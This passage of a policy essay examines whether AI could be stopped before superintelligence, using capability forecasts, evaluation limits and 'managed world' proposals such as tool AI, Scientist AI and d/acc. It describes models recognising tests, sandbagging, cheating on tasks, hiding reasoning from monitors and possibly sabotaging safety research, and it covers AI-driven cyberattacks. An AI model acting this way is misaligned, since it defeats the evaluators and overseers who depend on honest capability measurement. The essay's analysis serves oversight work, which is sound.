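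## Whether the threshold could be seen in advance

California's developers choose their own thresholds, but whoever chooses one still has to notice when a real system is about to reach it. People who say that humanity would see superintelligence coming may mean that researchers could forecast its arrival, that tests would reveal a system as it neared the threshold, or only that everyone would agree afterward that it had arrived. A plan to stop short of superintelligence needs at least the second, with tests early enough for someone to act on the results.

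### How early is early enough

Let M be the capability that testers measure today, and g the elicitation gap, the factor by which a system's real capability exceeds what the testers got out of it. Let T be the time capability takes to double, d the delay before anyone can actually stop development, and S the threshold. Developers stop in time only if

M × g × 2^(d/T) < S

Suppose capability means the length of task a system can complete, counted in hours of skilled human work, and the threshold is 1,000 hours. Testers measure 100 hours, but the system's actual capability is twice that and doubles every 4 months. If stopping takes 6 months, the system reaches 100 × 2 × 2^(6/4), or about 566 hours, which is below the threshold. If stopping takes 10 months, it reaches about 1,131 hours, which is above the threshold.

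These numbers are illustrative. No government has set a threshold in hours, and 1,000 hours, about half a working year, is just a round number. Only the doubling time is close to a real measurement. METR's latest value, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an account in The Information.

Solving the condition for d gives the longest safe delay, T × log2(S ÷ (M × g)). In the example, that is 4 × log2(5), or 9.3 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

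| Change to the example | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 months |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 8.4 months |
| Elicitation gap of 4 | 5.3 months |
| True measurement 2.3 times higher (230 hours) | 4.5 months |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 4.6 months |

If the gap is twice as large as the testers assumed, the warning time shrinks by exactly one doubling time. Small errors therefore add up quickly. A gap of 4 combined with the higher measurement would leave only about two weeks.

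The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and AI that speeds up AI research would shorten it. Suppose each doubling took 20% less time than the one before. The safe delay in the example would fall only from 9.3 months to about 8, because the system is little more than two doublings from the threshold. The difference would be much larger for a more distant threshold, since the shrinking doublings would all be over within 20 months, however many there were. No real process would do that, but the calculation shows why forecasters with nearly the same data can disagree by years. Mowshowitz also argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration move the expected dates.

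### What the smooth trends can predict

The best evidence for predictability is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to score each task's difficulty. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

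Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the estimated rate depends on the start date used. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In the example above, the last two estimates give safe delays that differ by about three months.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives similar results. It has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling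 every 4.3 months and 16.4 points means one every 3.7, close to METR's latest figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters derived the rule from models in METR's sample.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems to be more robust than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting those people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

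This is a problem for the stopping condition because the threshold is a level of capability. A regulator could know very accurately how fast AI is approaching the threshold and still misjudge the remaining distance by several months of progress. American weapon designers made an error of similar size in 1954, when the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb was about two and a half times what they expected.

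Forecasters can misjudge even a smooth trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The best model then stood at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra revisited her forecast ten months early in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November METR put the best models at about a working week, close to the 40-hour figure. Cotra was right about the direction and roughly right about the scale, but an error of one doubling, though small on a chart, would take three to four months from the time a government has to act.

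### Whether the trend measures the right thing

METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by software. Most definitions of superintelligence also require superiority at tasks that are harder to score. The November update therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

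Records of real work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is a small fraction of the working week that METR reports, and the increase since March implies a doubling about every five months rather than every 3.6. This is a rough calculation from two points at each date, and the Russian report notes OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved.

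The contrast is much starker at 80% reliability. Naam estimates that AI succeeds at that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from Epoch's index gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that the famous charts mislead people about both the level and the pace of AI.

METR would accept part of this. It has long described its horizon as closer to what a newly hired contractor could do than what an experienced employee could, and it found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. The disagreement is about which success rate matters for a threshold, and that depends on the danger. Someone running a hospital with AI needs it to be right nearly every time, but an attacker on a computer network can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, so a 50% horizon,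 or even a 10% one, would be the more relevant warning of attacks. Retrying doesn't always help, though. On tasks about as long as its own horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR has also measured other fields, where it found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If each field keeps to its own steady trend, this spread could give quite good warning of superintelligence under a definition that requires superiority at nearly all tasks. A field where AI is 100 times behind would need 6.6 doublings to catch up, or about two years at the current rate, so a regulator could watch the weak fields catch up one by one. But the weak fields may not follow the trend. Developers improve coding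 and mathematics with automatic checks, and nobody yet has an equally good method for teaching a model which research question to pursue. Progress in such a field might stay flat for years and then speed up once somebody found a good method.

### Jumps on a smooth curve

Some benchmark scores have already risen abruptly. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar games, while the best AI systems scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (Mowshowitz), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The scores up to March showed almost no trend to extrapolate.

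Steady improvement in an underlying skill can produce such a jump. Suppose a player needs ten correct inferences in a row to win a game. A model that gets each inference right 60% of the time wins about 0.6% of games. At 95% it wins 60%, and at 99% it wins 90%. The share of games won jumps suddenly even if accuracy on single inferences rises steadily. An index of many benchmarks smooths out such jumps because scores on different tests take off at different times. So the index can be predictable even when any particular ability, including the one a law forbids, is not.

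Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest case of a dangerous ability arriving early. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A seven-month jump on the worked example's scale would cut the safe delay from 9.3 months to 2.3.

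The details fit the idea of chained steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports "continued improvement" on separate hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI describes one of those simulations, in which Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and every other model failed all ten. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also sees the model as a sign of a dangerous threshold effect.

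Mowshowitz disagrees that the trend broke. In *Claude Mythos #3* he argues that Mythos is about where one would expect given its greater size, and that the real break was developers' renewed ability to build larger models. If he is right, Anthropic could have seen the jump coming because it knew the model's size, while outsiders had only the published scores and could not. A rule requiring developers to report the size of planned training runs would then improve outsiders' forecasts, though it would reveal little about what later training and scaffolding will add.

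### Catching a crossing as it happens

Detection also worked with Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested the model, judged its hacking ability dangerous, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software instead of selling it to everyone. Nobody had to predict the ability, because the company measured it before release, while it still controlled who could use the model.

But test results depended on when the model was tested. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, from the much stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. An inspector who had tested only the early version would have approved a model that was about to improve a great deal. Some commentators dismissed Mythos because of the early version's scores.

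Outside testers usually start later. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and its list of horizons omits some notable releases because it doesn't have the staff to test them all. It generally publishes results for public models, but the companies' strongest models are often still internal. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the company's internal models are included. METR's staff have sometimes had access to internal models, but this depends on company policy. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their November study of the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 60% in 11 weeks.

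The tests are also becoming too easy for the most capable models, and a tester cannot locate a model's limit if it passes nearly everything. By May, METR was warning that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both reassuring and worrying values. Estimates for the most capable models also depend more on how analysts process the results. METR (2026) described a correction in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Writing longer tasks helps, but testers need to know how long a person takes to do them. Timing a few experts on a 1,000-hour task would take half a year, and the models' time horizons would roughly triple in that time.

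Tests may also miss some of what a model can do, a shortfall called the elicitation gap. Before METR runs its main test, it tries the model on a small set of tasks, chooses the software around it (the scaffolding) and fixes spurious failures. A developer or a criminal with more time may find a better setup. techUK, a British trade association, notes in its summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that scaffolding still does a lot to advance the frontier. On ARC-AGI-3, letting GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning between moves was enough to raise its score to nearly perfect. No tester can rule out another such change. Any value of g is therefore a guess about tools that nobody has built yet, and a prudent regulator would set it well above the largest gap seen so far.

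Tests can also overstate an agent's abilities. Agents sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task, so METR has people check suspicious runs before it publishes a score.

### When the model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model does its best when tested. Models now commonly tell tests from real use, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this than before. Tests of tendency check whether a model behaves well when it could misbehave, but good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Tests of ability are harder to spoil, because a model can't solve a hard problem by pretending to. But it could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz lists sandbagging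 among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by a model, would affect the stopping condition in the same way as a large hidden elicitation gap. Better tools would not necessarily reveal it, and it might grow along with the model's abilities. Testers therefore look for evidence of intent as well as measuring scores. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used software to read the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The same monitoring caught many cases of the model cheating, which shows that reading the reasoning was of some use. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist raised METR's confidence in the measured capabilities.

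That source of evidence is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. The trend is especially dangerous for testing, because harder problems used to force models to write more, so inspectors could count on having more to read where the stakes were highest.

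In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report, which had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

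The favourable verdict therefore rests largely on an estimate of capability, which doubles every few months. A similar review next year could reach a different answer even if the monitoring and alignment methods were the same. METR had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report, on the risks of automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). These reviews can fairly be read as proof that outside scrutiny works, since METR saw private evidence and published an unwelcome opinion. But METR doubts that its methods would detect a higher risk, so it can't be relied on to warn of one.

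### Precursors as an alarm

Supporters of a limit have a good reply to much of this, which is that nobody needs to recognise superintelligence itself if some other ability reliably comes first. Automating AI research is the most popular candidate, because on most accounts it is how a developer would reach superintelligence quickly. The companies' frameworks and the Sanders and Casar bill already include it. OpenAI thinks laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Such a warning works if the time between the earlier ability and the danger is longer than the time people need to stop.

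Evidence from inside OpenAI gives some support to the idea that the threshold could be seen in advance, because automation is arriving piece by piece. In October its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. Researchers told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. If the remaining work is automated one piece at a time over a year or two, inspectors should see plenty of signs that the threshold is approaching.

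The objection is that the warning sign, automated research, may arrive within months of the danger. The skills AI still lacks for automating research, such as choosing a good question or noticing that a result makes no sense, are much the same as those it lacks elsewhere. Developers who found a way to train that judgement would complete the automation of research, and they might fix most of the other weak areas with the same method. Automated research would also shorten the doubling time, so people would have less time to respond than past trends suggested. One of OpenAI's pretraining specialists still felt better than the AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

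The objection is strongest against an alarm that waits for complete automation. It is much weaker against one set at partial automation, which is already visible and must come first. But it is hard to tell when a threshold for partial automation has been crossed. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, so the company may be some way short of its own threshold, a doubling, or well past it. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks it "has already been crossed". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones reports that McCandlish called this evidence proprietary and said it could help competitors.

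So the first serious early warning sign may have appeared without anyone being sure that it had. People may still disagree afterwards. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious software flaws than the 2025 baseline, and Epoch AI still couldn't say how much of the rise came from Mythos Preview's ability and how much from companies' sudden spending on looking for flaws.

A regulator can deal with an ambiguous alarm by acting on the upper end of the interval instead of the middle, and by setting the alarm far below the dangerous level. The stopping condition determines how far below. If governments need a year to act, then with the illustrative threshold of 1,000 hours, the gap of 2 and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the alarm has to sound when testers measure about 50 hours, a twentieth of the threshold. METR measured about 40 hours for the best models of November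 2026.

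## What a managed world below superintelligence would look like

If a warning comes in time and developers stop short of superintelligence, people would have to live, perhaps for decades, with very large numbers of AI systems like those of late 2026 or somewhat better, working for companies, armies, criminals and hospitals. Many supporters of a limit believe that people could manage such a world safely, but they mean different things by "safely".

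### What "managed safely" could mean

At a minimum, AI in a managed world would neither kill a large part of humanity nor bring down the institutions that keep people alive. Most people would also want to be able to correct mistakes and change course, which includes switching off a system, voting out the government that bought it, and later changing the limit on AI capabilities if it proved to be in the wrong place. Many would add that no small group should have captured power.

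A world can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A government that used AI to read every message and watch every laboratory might well prevent an engineered pandemic, but its citizens could never remove it. Thousands of competing firms, none of them dominant, might hand control of payments, electricity and drug supplies to systems that nobody understood well enough to replace. People would then have lost the ability to change course, even if nobody had seized power and nothing terrible had happened. Making models free to download spreads power but also lets anyone remove the safety measures, a tension Aguirre sees as acute.

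Enforcing the limit could itself do damage. The writers Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose have warned that a long halt to AI progress might require something like a global police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* responds with the history of nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulation made new plants uneconomic, the share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s, and the rest of the economy kept growing under ordinary government. This is good evidence that stopping one industry does not have to end in tyranny, but weaker evidence that light enforcement would be enough for AI, because AI software is much easier to copy and move than a reactor. AI Impacts acknowledges this, but points out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

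### Capable systems without an open-ended agent

Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio all think the worst danger comes from combining great ability with the independent pursuit of goals. Each would keep most of the ability and leave out most of the independence.

Drexler calls his version comprehensive AI services. A service does a bounded task and then stops. His main example is translation. A perfect translator might need superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Training it for quality and low cost does not reward spending computation on anything else, so acquiring money or resisting shutdown would make it a worse translator. Users still get general ability, because some services develop new ones. When a person asks for something new, one service clarifies the request, and others suggest designs, build and test a system, and monitor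 it in use.

Drexler's services could reach a superintelligent level, and together they might well meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence. Drexler also thinks that AI could automate basic AI research, quickly and recursively, without much danger if people manage the resulting products carefully. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid such automation. Drexler's world is "below superintelligence" only if the word means a single agent with open-ended goals.

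In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says that Tool AI must never fully combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that it must be controllable. For it to be controllable, people must make the important decisions, and when a system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee here means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Aguirre hopes that AI will help to supply the reasons by proving facts about programs, for example that a person can always shut one down. He would also combine limited components, none of them close to AGI, into larger systems that people can follow.

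AI has become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, so this hope now looks more realistic. But a proof covers only what someone has stated exactly. Researchers can state and prove that a program's off switch works, but they have no agreed formal definition of a system that never misleads its operator.

The most detailed design is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists and check the actions that AI agents propose. It could also eventually help researchers build superintelligence more safely, so it is as much a stage on the way to superintelligence as an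 alternative to it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers could train the central component, the Predictor, without creating a hidden agent. Software first labels the training data, marking a sentence from a web page as a claim that someone made at a certain time and place, and marking only things like measurements, computer calculations and proven statements as facts. The Predictor should then learn to explain why people lie or want power without learning to lie or want power itself. Developers train it only to match the probabilities that the evidence supports and never reward it for the effects of its answers, so training gives no advantage to answers that steer people.

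The safety argument rests partly on the number of errors a disaster would require. A Predictor could cause a disaster by understating the danger of some plan, but it would have to do so consistently over many related questions. Suppose a faulty Predictor had a one in ten chance of understating the danger on each question, and a disaster required 20 such errors. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10^20. Real errors are not independent, so the argument also needs the assumption that nothing in training pushes them in the same harmful direction.

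A guardrail then compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action if it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set limit. A limit of 3, in natural logarithms, lets the odds grow about 20-fold. The guardrail would then block an action that raised the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in ten million, but allow one that raised it from 10% to 50%. With a limit of 0.1, it would let an action raise a 10% chance of harm to at most 10.9%. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, where the Predictor forecasts what would follow. It also recommends independent checks and operational controls around the Predictor.

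Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or use of the Predictor inside an agent. They give requirements for the labelling software but no finished algorithm, so it is too early to know whether a Predictor built this way could compete with the best ordinary models.

### Whether the tools would stay tools

All three designs depend on people not turning the tools into agents, but it is easy to do so. A user can ask a good predictor which action would best achieve some goal, take the action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues admitted this in 2025. People had already done something similar with chatbots. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop and let it set its own subtasks. It worked badly,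 mainly because GPT-4 was poor at long plans. Later models are much better at them.

Bengio and colleagues reply that guardrails, security around the system and the law would have to prevent the conversion. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan only a short way ahead, or that avoid answering questions about what to do. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine generality, capability and autonomy, and shield those who build more limited ones. These measures could work on a few companies that keep their models on their own servers, but they would do little about a model that anyone can download and retrain.

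In early 2025, Aguirre judged that tools were "probably manageable" as long as they stayed comparable in power to the most advanced systems of the time. The best public models of December 2026 are well beyond that level, so his judgement doesn't automatically cover them.

Even if people could keep AI as a tool, competition might make them unwilling to. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the standard argument in 2016. An agent that carries out its own plans saves its owner the time and expense of a person in the middle, and it also learns faster because it can choose its own experiments. If an agent could take a step every two seconds but had to wait a minute for someone to approve each one, it would run about 30 times slower. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous AI.

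Drexler's reply separates tactics from strategy. In markets and on battlefields, the need for speed gives people a strong reason to hand over tactical control. They have less reason to hand over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and need less speed, and they can evaluate advice before acting on it. This seems right for decisions such as whether to start a war or merge two companies. But a general who decides whether to fight, and leaves every move after that to software, has given up a good deal of control over how the war goes. Users have already handed over many small decisions. For example, an engineer let Fable 5.2 direct its own team of agents for eight days. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of the competition, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree if safer systems already provide most of the benefits.

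Bounded services might also combine into an unbounded system. A company could connect services for market research, planning, writing software and monitoring sales, and run them in a loop with the instruction to keep increasing its market share. Each service would finish its task and stop, but the loop would continue, and its goal has no natural limit. Drexler answers that a system of many services is not equivalent to one agent and need not pursue any single goal. Developers also decide what resources each component gets and which others it can communicate with, so people can inspect how the components fit together even if they can't see inside them. He admits that researchers need to study further when agent-like behaviour would emerge. His reply is convincing where one careful developer designs the whole system, but less so where thousands of customers connect services from different sellers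 and nobody has a plan of the whole system.

### Making the world harder to break

Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on the design of AI systems than on what people do with them. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expected AI's effects to spread slowly, people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. In a slide presentation of the same title, Narayanan said of catastrophic risk, "We have work to do but we're on track".

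Their main defence is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they contrasted it with nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best private ones, so a government that relied on nonproliferation would gain little time and would need ever tighter controls to keep it. Resilience relies on defences in many places. Someone who gets advice on biological weapons from an AI still has to obtain materials and equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA wherever the advice came from. For years, anyone has been able to download software tools that find certain security flaws better than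 unaided people can. Defenders, who had better access to their own systems, eventually benefited more from these tools than attackers did, though the early years of internet attacks were difficult.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society. They want to reform institutions as well as protect them. For example, if AI finds drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would ask how to speed up the trials. They propose no threshold, because they assume that highly capable models will be widely available and want a society that can cope with them.

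The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that this underestimates how fast AI spreads, because the boldest users set the pace. Hospitals adopted official AI tools slowly, but many doctors used ChatGPT anyway, and one study found that 76% of the doctors it covered had used it for clinical decisions. The adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, which face little regulation and know the technology best. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse relies on resilience.

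The AI Futures Project thinks that audits and monitoring will control AI only while it remains near human level. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which is good enough against petty criminals but useless against a determined national intelligence service. However, its researchers accept that such controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did little by itself. They therefore object mainly to the expectation that AI will stay controllable without anyone limiting its development, and an effective limit would answer much of their objection. How much it would answer depends on where the limit is, because the best agents of 2026 are neither weak nor passive. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement among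 the measures both camps support.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would go further and choose which technologies to speed up. His 2023 essay proposed "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and a few related words. Governments, donors and companies would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others, such as secure software, early detection of disease and better ways to check information. Some of this work has begun. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans for protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures and better computer security for organisations that can't afford their own.

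Air filters are appealing because they can slow the spread of a virus and are no use as a weapon, but some viruses are much harder to contain than others. If each infected person passes a new virus to two others, the outbreak shrinks once transmission falls by more than half, but if each infects six, transmission has to fall by more than 83%. The best objection to Buterin is that attackers may have the easier job in some fields, since a defender has to protect nearly everyone and an attacker needs only one gap. Many defensive tools, such as software that finds security flaws, can also help attackers. His supporters can answer that defenders often have a head start, and that the balance depends partly on spending, which people can change. In 2025 Buterin added a fallback, an ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if defences fell badly behind.

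### Using the time to do safety research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about the risk of AI seeking power, treats very capable AI mainly as a source of labour. In a 2025 essay he described a "sweet spot" of ability, where AI can greatly speed up safety work but can't yet overpower people who take sensible precautions. Developers would try to stay there as long as possible and direct much of their AI labour to alignment, monitoring and better evidence about risk. They would go further only when that work justified it. Aguirre would also allow going further once it is safe, but wants humanity as a whole to decide.

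The sweet spot may be very narrow, or may not exist. Any system good enough to do safety research is probably good enough to do other AI research, and a company under pressure will be tempted to use it for that. People may also be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A misaligned system could sabotage the work without anyone noticing, and even an honest one could produce plausible nonsense. The second problem is already visible. Kapoor and colleagues report that when frontier agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The experts could tell, which is reassuring, but the rejections also suggest that the agents were not yet good enough for the most valuable safety work, so developers might have to get closer to dangerous capabilities before Carlsmith's plan worked.

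Carlsmith would reply that much safety work is easier to check than to do. Researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether an AI-designed monitor finds it, or ask one system to look for flaws in another's argument. They can also use less capable systems, which they have more reason to trust, to watch the more capable ones. His plan requires each round of work to make the next a little safer, not AI to solve alignment in one step, but it does require somebody to hold development back in the meantime.

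### Four premises

The case for a managed world below superintelligence comes down to four premises, though none of these writers states it in exactly this form:

1. People can still check the work that matters.
2. No AI system, and no group using one, can defeat everyone else.
3. Harm arrives slowly enough for institutions to respond.
4. Development does not drift past the threshold.

If people can check the work, they find out when something goes wrong. If harm arrives slowly, they have time to act. If nobody can defeat everyone else, they still have the power to act. The fourth premise keeps the other three true in later years. If all four hold, mistakes will still happen, but people can recover from them.

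| Proposal | Premise it does most to support | Means | Does it need a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | People can check the work | Bounded tasks and inspectable connections | No |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Development stays below the threshold | Compute caps and liability | Yes |
| Scientist AI | People can check the work | A predictor without goals that checks agents | For agents, until someone can make them safe |
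| Normal technology | Harm arrives slowly | Gradual adoption, audits and resilience | No |
| Buterin's defence first | Nobody can defeat everyone else | Widely shared protective technology | Only as a fallback |
| Carlsmith's sweet spot | Development stays below the threshold | Deliberate delay while AI does safety work | Yes, for a time |

How much checking is enough depends on how fast the harm from a bad decision spreads and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a day, one in 10,000 of them is badly wrong, and reviewers check a random 1,000 each day. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing a bad decision on any given day, so finding the first would take about ten days on average. By then the system would have made roughly 1,000 bad decisions. That is tolerable for small loans, because the bank can repay the customers, but it might not be for changes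 to a power grid.

The four premises also don't rule out power ending up in a few hands. A company whose systems passed every check could legally come to own most of the economy by selling better services, without defeating anyone. Aguirre says the most about this. His suggestions include AI developed by public bodies or nonprofits, funds that hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens, and AI assistants legally required to put their users' interests first. The other plans would need similar measures or a fifth premise.

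The first three premises could each fail at a different level of capability. People might lose the ability to check AI research long before any system could defeat a government, or the other way round. A threshold meant to keep the world manageable has to lie below the lowest of those levels, which could be well short of superintelligence under any of the definitions.

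## Dangers that remain without superintelligence

A limit at superintelligence would leave today's AI systems in use, including by people who misuse them. The world's safety would then depend on whether people could check the work that matters, whether anyone could defeat everyone else, and whether harm came slowly enough for institutions to respond. Computer crime offers the most evidence so far, because attackers already use the kind of AI that a limit would allow.

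### Attacks on computers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. The attackers use programs in which AI agents search a network exhaustively for weak points and learn at once from each failure (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security testers developed these programs for legitimate work, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security intelligence firm, found such programs running on 8,105 machines. Some of those machines presumably belong to legitimate testers.

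Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with 303 in the whole of September (about 10 a day), according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, puts the number at fewer than 200 a month from April to June and links many of the attacks to AI tools. The regulator's count leaves out financial and telecoms firms, so the real number is probably higher. But one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

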